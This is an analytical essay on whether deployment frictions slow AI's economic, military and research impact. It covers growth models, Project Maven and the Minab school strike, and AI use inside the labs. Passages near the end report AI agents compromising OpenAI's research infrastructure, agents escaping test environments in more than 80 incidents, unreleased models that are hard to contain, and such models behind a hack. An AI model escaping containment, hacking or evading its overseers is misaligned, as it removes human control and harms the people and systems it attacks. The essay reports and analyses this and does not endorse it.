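To study how quickly output could approach these limits, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how much past growth came from automation. They find that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. The main benefit of automating a task is that machines keep getting better at it much faster than people do.

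They then simulated two futures in which automation also speeds up research. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. If the whole economy starts to improve like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

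Part of the evidence for the first future is shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure how much work machines had taken over in each period, a step they describe as heroic. They estimate that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation had been half as fast as the tool's figures show, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

Other economists find faster growth under similar assumptions. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues shows that runaway growth can occur despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

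Jones concludes that growth won't speed up much until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. But he adds that weak links may bring the dangers sooner, while delaying the benefits, because breaking a single link can do great damage. Someone with an AI that was superhuman only at software could use it to hack the financial system. So an AI could matter a great deal to anyone planning or fearing a decisive action, even if it had little effect on GDP.

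### Shulman's reply

Shulman's claim that very capable chatbots would more than double GDP, even with strong cost disease, looks bold beside a gain of 18%. If cognitive work is a third of the economy, as Jones and Tonetti assume, and σ = 0.5, the formula implies that unlimited cognitive work raises total output to 1.5 times its starting level. For total output to double, the output of everything else must also rise by a third. With σ = 0.3, the output of everything else must rise by about 68%.

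Shulman does expect AI to improve everything else. His 2021 list included coaching manual workers, and he told 80,000 Hours that AI could see and hear through a worker's phone and guide them through tasks they lack the skill to do alone. Displaced office workers could take such jobs without years of training, so H would rise because there would be more workers and each would do more. He also thinks most wages pay for something other than lifting and moving things, which suggests that AI could cover more than a third of the economy.

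A doubling therefore seems plausible at σ = 0.5 and difficult at 0.3. Nobody has shown that coaching can raise the output of manual work by close to a third across a whole economy. Licensing would also limit the gains, since a coached amateur still can't legally do much of what an electrician or a nurse does.

He also argues from history. Farming once made up most of the economy, and cost disease shrank its share as farming became more productive, yet people are now hundreds of times richer than before the Industrial Revolution. Automating most of today's economy should bring another large gain. This is a strong answer to the view that bottlenecks rule out great wealth, but a much weaker answer to the friction reply, because the earlier gain took more than two centuries.

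### Waiting for experiments

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that processes that need calendar time could limit growth. Adding people doesn't shorten a pregnancy, and learning how a brain develops over 80 years takes 80 years unless researchers find a substitute. Some people say experiments in general have the same limit. Shulman thinks chemists and materials scientists can avoid most of the wait by running many experiments at once and using better simulations, and he hadn't found a process that would stop fast growth.

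Even so, testing could become the main bottleneck in research. In the formula, hypotheses would be A and tests would be H. If AI produced hypotheses much faster but laboratories tested them no faster than before, most of the extra hypotheses would go untested.

But a growing backlog wouldn't mean that discovery had slowed. Jones points out that people must still decide which hypothesis to test. If AI also helped with that choice, a laboratory could make more discoveries with the same number of experiments.

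### People fill the gaps

In another of the debates that MIRI hosted in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued from bottlenecks that change would be gradual. He said that at every stage people will do whatever AI can't yet do, so we shouldn't expect many points at which a small improvement in AI suddenly transforms its impact. Ngo thinks culture, by contrast, made a sudden difference to early humans because there was no other intelligent species from which they could have learned it gradually.

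Yudkowsky replied that something like this was part of why he expected little effect on GDP until AI could bypass the human economy entirely. Until then, AI would add one new ability at a time to industries that otherwise ran on human work. People would build those industries, take the profits and not try anything more ambitious. He said he found this lack of ambition hard to understand, but that most rich people seem to prefer not to disrupt things.

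The formula is consistent with both Ngo's view and Yudkowsky's. With σ = 0.5 and nobody changing jobs, an AI that goes from 10% of the work to 20% raises the limit on output from 1.11 to 1.25. Going from 80% to 90% doubles the limit, from 5 to 10, and reaching 95% doubles it again. Because people do the remaining tasks, AI starts to affect output early, as Ngo expects. But most of the effect comes late, and an AI that needs no people has no limit of this kind, which is Yudkowsky's case.

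This weakens Christiano's premise that slightly worse AI is nearly as useful. An AI that leaves a tenth of the work to people can raise output only half as far as one that leaves a twentieth, though it may seem only slightly worse. How much growth people see beforehand then depends on how long AI takes to get through the later stages of automation. If AI took over another tenth of the economy each year, with σ = 0.5, output would triple in the four years before the first year in which it doubled, easily passing Christiano's test. If AI went from doing half of the work to doing all of it within a year, output could at most have doubled before that year began.

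## Do the same frictions hold back armed forces?

The military half of Christiano's argument depends on rivals using slightly weaker AI before anyone builds superintelligence, but not on GDP growth.

Armed forces escape some of the frictions that slow companies. A defence ministry largely regulates itself, and one minister can order thousands of units to adopt a system. But armed forces are old, hierarchical organisations that rarely get to test their methods, and some of their frictions have no close equivalent in business.

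### What slows an army down

American officials start drafting a defence budget about two years before anyone can spend the money. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office found that major weapons programmes were taking almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first version. That pace may suit a submarine, but AI software would become obsolete several times in that period.

In 2017 the Pentagon bought software in the same stages as hardware: development, production, then maintenance. Project Maven, its programme for applying AI to military intelligence, avoided this with a flexible contract that treated the software as permanently in development, so contractors could keep changing it. During one deployment in Europe they updated it 62 times in ten months.

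Military AI is harder to test than hospital AI, because the events that matter most are rare. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities until 2024, discusses the example of AI that watches for nuclear attack. He was interviewed for a Texas National Security Review podcast, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026). Developers would have to train such a system on simulated launches, since there are no real ones to learn from. Horowitz points out that human operators train on the same simulations, so the AI only has to do better than they do. That is a fair standard, but developers would still need to show that the AI meets it.

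Secret work also runs on separate computer networks, and a commercial model needs security approval to run there. Anthropic released its first Claude 3 models in March 2024. Palantir, a data-analysis company, had Claude 3 running on a secret-level network by that November, about eight months later.

Doctrine (the written guidance on how a force fights) and training usually change even later. The US Army did not announce until March 2026, nine years after the Maven programme began, that its Combined Arms Command would build Maven into training.

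Poor training is a particular problem with AI because it can lead people to trust a system too much. Horowitz defines automation bias as trusting an algorithm more than its known accuracy justifies. If an algorithm is right 80% of the time and its users treat it as 95% reliable, they expect 5 errors in 100 and get 20. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and those who knew more judged it better, so a short course could be worse than no training.

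### Adoption-capacity theory

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz uses his adoption-capacity theory to explain why some forces adopt an innovation and others don't. According to the theory, once states know about an innovation, its spread depends mostly on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it.

| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change | Who adopted it |
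|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-carrier warfare | High | High | Very few navies; most preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | A few states; many others that could have built them relied on an ally |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda, but not older groups such as the Provisional IRA |

Success can make change harder. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but the Royal Navy was the world's best at using battleships and saw the carrier mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realized that a carrier was a mobile airfield.

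Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He thought Maven, which sorted video from drones, would be comparatively easy to adopt because it threatened no high-status job and didn't change how any service fought. But the US military never funded production of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier without a pilot, and Horowitz blamed bureaucratic resistance. He also noted that the Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, had been hesitant about uncrewed aircraft.

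On this theory, armed forces will readily adopt AI that speeds up work they already do, and resist AI that would make their most prestigious careers obsolete. So they could use AI widely and still benefit much less than a force designed around it would.

The theory is less definite about how long a leader can stay ahead. Training an advanced model takes a lot of expensive hardware, but running or copying a finished one is cheap. Rivals should catch up quickly if military AI stays close to commercial AI, but they will find it harder if the most important uses come from secret military research. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects AI's general-purpose character to limit first-mover advantages in most areas. That would support the continuity argument, which depends on rivals having AI nearly as good as the leader's.

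### How long electricity took

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) are more pessimistic about the speed of adoption and the prospects of countries that start behind. They studied how electricity changed armed forces between the late nineteenth century and the Second World War, and they date two military uses of electricity.

| Use | Enabling invention | First military version | First use in war | Wide adoption |
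|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1888 | 1900 | 1904–05 | 1914 |
| Radio in air forces | 1888 | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | 1938 |
| Electric gun-firing in navies | 1886 | Early 1870s | First World War | 1914 |
| Electric gun-firing in armies | 1886 | 1950s | 1960s | 1960s |

The radio dates are stronger evidence of friction than the gun dates. The leading navy adopted radio widely 26 years after the discovery of radio waves, and the first air force to equip itself fully did so 50 years after the discovery. The Royal Navy, however, was firing guns electrically before anyone had built the motor that Ding and Dafoe count as the enabling invention. The entry for armies refers to the minigun, a new weapon that General Electric developed in the 1950s and the United States bought in thousands in the 1960s. Its late date mostly reflects when engineers designed it.

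The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, and officers caused much of the delay. A captain at sea had been master of his ship, and radio let superiors on land give him orders. Even Bradley Fiske, a naval officer and inventor who had promoted electricity for decades, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". It took the First World War, several acts of Congress and orders from President Wilson to overcome the officers' resistance.

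Submarines spread much faster than electricity did. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet. Ding and Dafoe attribute the difference to electricity having more general uses. A submarine fleet needs a small group of specialists, but an electrified force needs electricians nearly everywhere. Fiske complained that the Navy's best electricians kept leaving for civilian jobs.

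Russia started behind, with a weak electrical industry that depended on imports, although some of its submarines matched the best foreign ones. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could listen to Russian orders over the radio. About 100,000 Russian soldiers were captured. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them, and that the rest don't automatically catch up.

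They think AI's largest military effects could take until around the 2050s if it follows electricity's timetable, counting from the early 2010s. They acknowledge that adoption may be speeding up in general. The comparison with electricity is also as doubtful for armies as for offices, since both can run AI largely on computers and networks they already have.

Their own history also shows that war can speed up adoption. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes in August 1914, and four years later its factories were producing 30,000 a year. War puts pressure on an army much as the threat of bankruptcy does on a company, but war is rare, and an army that adopts slowly in peacetime may suffer no visible loss. The military *d* therefore depends heavily on whether a country is fighting or believes it soon will be.

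### Drones in Ukraine

The war has put Ukraine under extreme pressure to adopt new weapons quickly. In 2022 volunteers were attaching explosives to small racing drones, which a pilot steers by watching video through goggles. Ukraine's defence ministry estimates that the country made about 2.2 million drones of all kinds in 2024, and it planned to buy about 4.5 million of the goggle-flown type in 2025. Ukraine also created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems in 2024, so officers who were good with drones could win promotion without having to persuade tank commanders.

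Autonomous guidance spread more slowly. Jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone just before impact, but guidance software can lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and steer the drone for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that such software raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

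Yet Ukraine bought only about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, roughly 0.5% of the total. In 2025 the drone-software company Auterion agreed to send it another 33,000 guidance kits, enough for under 1% of the drones planned for that year. Cost, reliability and a cheap alternative limited the use of AI guidance. Many drones are now controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam.

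Ukraine's army was desperate and changed how it fought within about two years, but it relied mostly on cheap hardware and human pilots. Russia adapted almost as quickly and was early to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale. Neither side kept a technical lead for long, as Horowitz would expect of technology built from commercial parts.

### Project Maven, from drone video to Iran

Maven is the best-documented case of a large military adopting AI over several years.

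| Date | Stage | Speed or scale |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | The Pentagon founds Maven to analyse drone video | $70 million at first |
| December 2017 | Intelligence analysts use it against Islamic State | Eight months after founding |
| 2020 | First live-fire exercise, against a dummy or disused tank | 743 minutes for the targeting process |
| February 2024 | US air strikes in Iraq and Syria | More than 85 strikes |
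| May 2025 | The Pentagon raises the contract limit to $1.3 billion | More than 20,000 users |
| February 2026 | The US-Israeli war on Iran begins | More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours |

Google was an early contractor but let its contract lapse after staff protested, and Palantir took over. The system grew from labelling objects in video to combining satellite images, intercepted signals and other data on one screen. It suggests targets, ranks them and matches them to weapons, and it can pass a person's decision to fire straight to the weapon.

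By 2024, the targeting process that had taken 743 minutes took less than one. A senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That year, a cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did work comparable to that of some 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Access spread faster than regular use, as it has in companies. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had about 13,000 Maven accounts, but only around 2,500 people logged in at least a few times a week.

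Analysts had Maven within months of its founding, but it was not used in air strikes on the scale of February 2024 for nearly seven years. Large language models were deployed faster. The Pentagon began adding Claude in late 2024, about 15 months before the war on Iran started. The newer AI needed much less preparation because the secure network, data feeds and trained users were already in place. This fits Christiano's claim that deployment lags shrink, although the system's maturity probably explains more of the speedup than the AI's ability to install itself.

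Before AI, American staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision reportedly raised this to about 1,000, and language models to 5,000. The role each model played in Iran is less clear. The *Washington Post* reported that Claude was running inside Maven at the time. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, later credited a version of xAI's Grok with helping the military hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Both accounts can be true, because Maven can run several models.

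### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. A UN mission counted 157 dead, and Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children were killed.

The basic error was in the intelligence record, which nobody had adequately updated after the site changed (Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*).

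AI's role is less certain. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials listed over-reliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, a weaker claim than the article's title makes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, the retired general, said he believed a person made the final decision.

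None of this is an official finding. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), again relaying Bloomberg, says the report had been nearly finished for months when advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told staff it would not be released until at least 3 November. *Newsweek* reported that the Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outlook India*. Amodei told an interviewer in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

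An out-of-date record would have misled human analysts too. The stronger argument against AI is that it leaves officers less time to check each target. At 30 targets an hour, an officer has two minutes for each, and at 80, 45 seconds. Even if the share of mistaken targets stays the same, ten times as many targets means ten times as many mistakes, and automation bias would raise the share. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

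On 9 March, nine days after the Minab strike, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote that Maven would become an official long-term programme by September. A disaster on this scale could have slowed adoption, much as one accident took Cruise's robotaxis off California's streets. In July, lawmakers were still demanding the findings of the investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Congress could have cut Maven's funding, but no outside regulator had the power to switch the system off.

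### Washington and Beijing push for speed

In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. In it he told officials to make the latest commercial models available within 30 days of public release; Claude 3 had taken eight months to reach a secret network. In May the Pentagon announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, would supply advanced AI on classified networks. American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but a directive last updated in 2023 requires senior officials to review many of them. It also requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

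An order from senior leaders doesn't guarantee results. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, under a programme called Replicator, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

"Intelligentised" warfare has been an official goal in China since at least 2019. Its leaders have proposed developing uncrewed and intelligent forces faster under the 2026–30 five-year plan. The government also presses private companies to share technology with the military, which makes sense if Ding and Dafoe are right about civilian industry. But China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have little recent combat experience to learn from, and Xi Jinping has removed many senior officers, including some who ran procurement. Outsiders see mostly parades, tenders and official documents, so they can tell little about how well Chinese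 units use AI.

### When the supplier objects

In 2026 the Pentagon also met friction from a supplier, Anthropic, which had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The two fell out over Anthropic's terms of use because, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. In his January strategy, Hegseth had told officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

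On 4 March, four days after the war began, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the armed forces six months to stop using its products. Anthropic sued. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the ruling left the military free to choose another supplier. It only barred the government from punishing Anthropic, for instance by telling military contractors to stop unrelated business with it.

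A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the Pentagon's label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The court relied on a broad reading of a law on the security of federal supply chains. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests the decision may make other contractors more careful about making disputes with the Pentagon public.

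By September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven. Palantir's chief technology officer said Maven now used models from xAI and OpenAI, as well as others whose weights anyone can download. The Pentagon lost some months of work and one of the strongest model families because of the refusal, but the programme continued. A supplier's objection can slow deployment much only if no rival has a comparable model or all the leading developers object together. Such an objection could matter more later if one company pulls far ahead.

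### Has AI changed who would win?

The United States could already find and bomb Iranian targets, and AI seems mainly to have sped up that work. In 2003, US forces did comparable targeting work in Iraq with about a hundred times as many staff. The Iran campaign hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or 500 a day, a tenth of the 5,000 a day that Maven could reportedly process. Missiles, aircraft and the choice of what was worth hitting probably limited the campaign more than the supply of targets did. Similar bottlenecks hold down total output in an economy.

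Ukraine is a better candidate for a shift in the military balance, because drones have helped a smaller army hold off a larger one. But AI guided few of those drones, at least up to 2025, and Russia soon had similar ones.

AI might affect relations between states before it changes who would win a war. Horowitz worries about nuclear powers, such as North Korea, that doubt they could retaliate after a surprise attack. A government that expects an enemy to strike at machine speed may decide to launch on warning, or give junior commanders advance permission to fire. It could do so even if its enemy's AI were worse than it believed.

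Whether armed forces adopt AI faster than companies depends on the use. They are already ahead in intelligence analysis and targeting, where they have the data and the command structure, and no licensing board can block its use. Close to 25,000 American personnel were using Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for this work, in March 2026, equal to about 2% of the active-duty force. Armed forces were behind in ordinary office work. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its department-wide chatbot service, in December 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out.

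*d* looks like one or two years for AI that fits into systems an army already has. It could easily be ten years or more in peacetime for a force rebuilt around autonomous weapons, which would need different careers, factories and doctrine. If superintelligence followed intermediate AI by two years, its builder would probably face rivals that plan and find targets much faster than today but still fight largely with the ships, aircraft and missiles they had before. A war or a serious scare between the United States and China could shorten the longer delay, as the First World War did for radio. But even in wartime, Ukraine needed about two years to rebuild its army around drones that people flew by hand.

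## Does AI research escape the frictions?

The friction reply is strongest if the obstacles to using AI barely slow AI research, so that *s*, the delay they add to the path to superintelligence, is close to zero. There are good reasons to expect *s* to be small. A company that builds AI can give a new model to its own researchers as soon as it works, without the reviews that slow a large customer's purchase. It already has the data and technical staff, and it doesn't have to negotiate with a supplier. AI researchers in the United States don't need a license, as doctors do. They can also find mistakes quickly. A hospital may need years to test a system, but a researcher who changes a training method can often see within days whether a small test model has improved, and a failed test mostly wastes computing time.

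Yudkowsky relies on this difference. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he expects the system that ends the world to be a research prototype, because prototypes are much more advanced than anything a company can yet sell. One of his scenarios takes place almost entirely through internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own AI before or without public release. The developer tries an AI on a dozen internal experiments, sets the next version to work on itself, and decides not to alert an outsider, all without needing approval from customers or regulators.

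### What OpenAI's researchers do with agents

The most detailed public figures on internal deployment come from OpenAI's two *Research acceleration* reports, published in September and November 2026. Both cover coding agents, which carry out tasks by writing and running code. The table combines the September figures with November figures given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

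| Measure at OpenAI | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Success without human help on tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| The same for tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Median researcher's agent use per day, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |
| The same for a researcher at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 (October) |
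| Agent workdays for each human workday | Under 1 (before June) | 3.1 (mid-August) |

At the start of 2026 the median researcher used agents only modestly, but by mid-August used them every day. That is much faster than the few years an ordinary firm might need to reorganise. As agents took over troubleshooting, fewer people came to the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues fix broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

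The success rates probably overstate how much the agents improved. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the rise could come from better choices of task. Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

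The spending figures measure activity at the prices outside customers pay, which may be well above OpenAI's own costs. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, fits a trend to the same kind of data, and the rise from $600 to $2,400 in about two months matches that trend. But spending also rises when researchers switch to more expensive models, or when a model uses more text to do the same job.

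People still do the parts of research that are hardest to check. In the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the 4–8 hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers interviewed for the November report complained of agents' poor research judgment and "AI slop". The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

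Ramez Naam, a futurist and writer, thinks these figures undermine forecasts of imminent superintelligence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark trends imply. The benchmark trends imply tasks 33 times as long as in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as in Google's. If he is right, *g* is longer than benchmarks suggest, but that doesn't mean friction is holding the labs back. OpenAI's researchers have plainly adopted agents, and are now limited mostly by what the agents can do.

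### How much faster does the research go?

More agent use doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Anthropic tries to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026, though the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI, made the best outside attempt to measure the speed-up. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

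METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's AI R&D. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

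Doubling the overall rate of progress would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the training method uses that power. Suppose growth in training compute contributes *c* to the rate of capability growth and better methods contribute *m*, for a total of *m* + *c*. If AI doubles that total without speeding up compute growth, methods have to improve at 2*m* + *c*. That is 2.5 to 3 times the old rate if *c* is between half of *m* and all of it, which matches Cotra's estimate.

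Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each, so the two matter equally. Tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power then takes nine times as much work. Allowing for uncertainty, she gets a range of 4 to 9 times, and raises it to perhaps 10 because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

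OpenAI's survey suggests a much smaller multiplier. The median respondent said that, hypothetically, they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. If 60% of a team with agents produces as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. People may have reasons other than output for not wanting to lose colleagues, and the two companies may differ. But 1.7 and 12 are too far apart for anyone to be confident about the true figure.

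Even on Cotra's numbers, a tenfold increase in researchers' work only doubles overall progress, because experiments are a scarce input that limits research in the same way that bottlenecks limit GDP. But this bottleneck can't be very tight if METR's central estimate is right and AI explains nearly all of the speed-up. If researchers' work and experiments started with equal weight and had an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited work could at most double the rate of discovery, while doubling overall progress requires that rate to rise at least 2.5-fold. So either the two inputs replace each other more easily than this elasticity implies, or the true speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range, or extra chips contributed to it.

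A lasting doubling in speed would considerably strengthen the friction reply. A step in capability that used to take four years would take two, halving *g*, while a hospital would still need as long to test a system.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can add to the friction by delaying a model's release. If it holds a model back for a year, customers start adopting it a year later, but its own researchers can use it without delay, so *d* rises by a year while *s* stays at zero.

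*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, suggests that this is already happening. More than two dozen sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe they can be released safely. Staff and outside researchers are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some want the companies to stop training new models.

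An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic addressed internal deployment more directly, saying that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said that its responsibility begins in training and covers the company's own use of models, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security work. Such a delay slows research as well as release, so it raises *s* too.

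Faster progress also makes a delay in release matter more. If the public is six months behind the laboratory and AI starts improving twice as fast, the public is behind by what used to be a year's progress. The gap between the best AI and the AI the public knows can therefore widen even if companies wait no longer than before.

People outside the companies see some of what the unreleased models can do. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that unreleased models were behind the July hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These events show that strong systems exist, but not how many copies are running or how much they speed up research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public needs more information. It proposes publishing AI's share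 of the research, how well people oversee agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

The gap in public awareness predates the current debate about releases. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that daily life had changed little since computers became able to converse, and that most people still thought of AI as chatbots and better search.

Christiano allowed for a version of this outcome in which AI's impact is large but concentrated in a few firms. His argument about rivals could still apply among those firms. Anthropic and OpenAI both have strong unreleased models, so neither could assume it was the only company with one. A government without access to such models would be in a much weaker position.

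A company can't sell a model it won't release. Mills describes a compromise that some people favour, in which companies keep their frontier models to themselves but offer products based on them for business, science and mathematics. These products could have much of the economic effect of releasing the models, so a policy that looks like complete secrecy might delay diffusion only modestly.

### What developers need from everyone else

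AI companies depend on chips that other companies make in a few enormous factories. They also need buildings and electricity, which permits and grid shortages can hold up as they do for any other company. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In its survey, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep agents, but only 30% of its computing power, which suggests that computing power is harder to do without than colleagues. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so the record can't be attributed entirely to agents.

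In Cotra's formula, halving the computing power for experiments would cut the rate of discovery by about 29%, and making up the loss would take twice as much research work. Because AI would add so much work, a developer could recover from a moderate shortage of chips. A long shortage would be harder to overcome, because training also needs chips and extra work can't fully replace them.

Developers also need money. A researcher who uses $2,400 of AI a day uses $600,000 worth in a year of 250 working days at list prices, not counting salaries or the cost of training models. Most of it has to come from customers or investors. If hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly, developers earn less and may have to buy fewer chips, as Amodei's caution about data centres shows. Investors can cover the shortfall for a while if they expect the customers to come later. Anthropic went public in 2026, so it can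 now sell shares on the stock market. Slow adoption would slow research much more if it convinced investors that the customers would never come.

The companies also impose some friction on themselves. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) of its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it added restrictions to Astra because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

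In the week after those restrictions, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models in the work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The amount allotted to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. So researchers mostly moved the chips to other projects. OpenAI doesn't say how useful those projects were, and the restrictions may have slowed progress more than the allocation figures suggest. But a two-week pause is much shorter than the years a new drug spends in trials.

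Outsiders can try to interfere when internal research causes harm elsewhere. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments, EconoTimes reported. The state wants a court to order safeguards. If it wins, those safeguards could slow internal research directly, which is the kind of friction that would weaken the reply. But California sued only after public incidents, and a state would have much less to object to in research that stays contained.

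Chips, electricity, money and safety rules all make *s* greater than zero. None has yet delayed the leading companies by anything close to the years that projects in medicine or construction can be delayed. A long shortage of power or investment could, but it would also make AI more expensive for everyone else to use.

### Does capability depend on wide use?

A more fundamental objection is that a company can't build superintelligence by working alone, however fast its researchers go. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the fullest case for this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks an AI that improves itself inside a data centre would keep improving at tests without getting much better at most of what the tests are meant to measure.

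Reed starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it can practise. Developers now create much of that practice by hand. An engineer at Mechanize, a company that supplies practice environments, may spend a week building one to fix a single weakness in a model. For most valuable work, there is no suitable record of the work being done. Books about politics and business describe or comment on the work, and Reed compares learning from them to learning chess from commentary without ever seeing a game. Programming is an exception because the code on the internet is the work itself.

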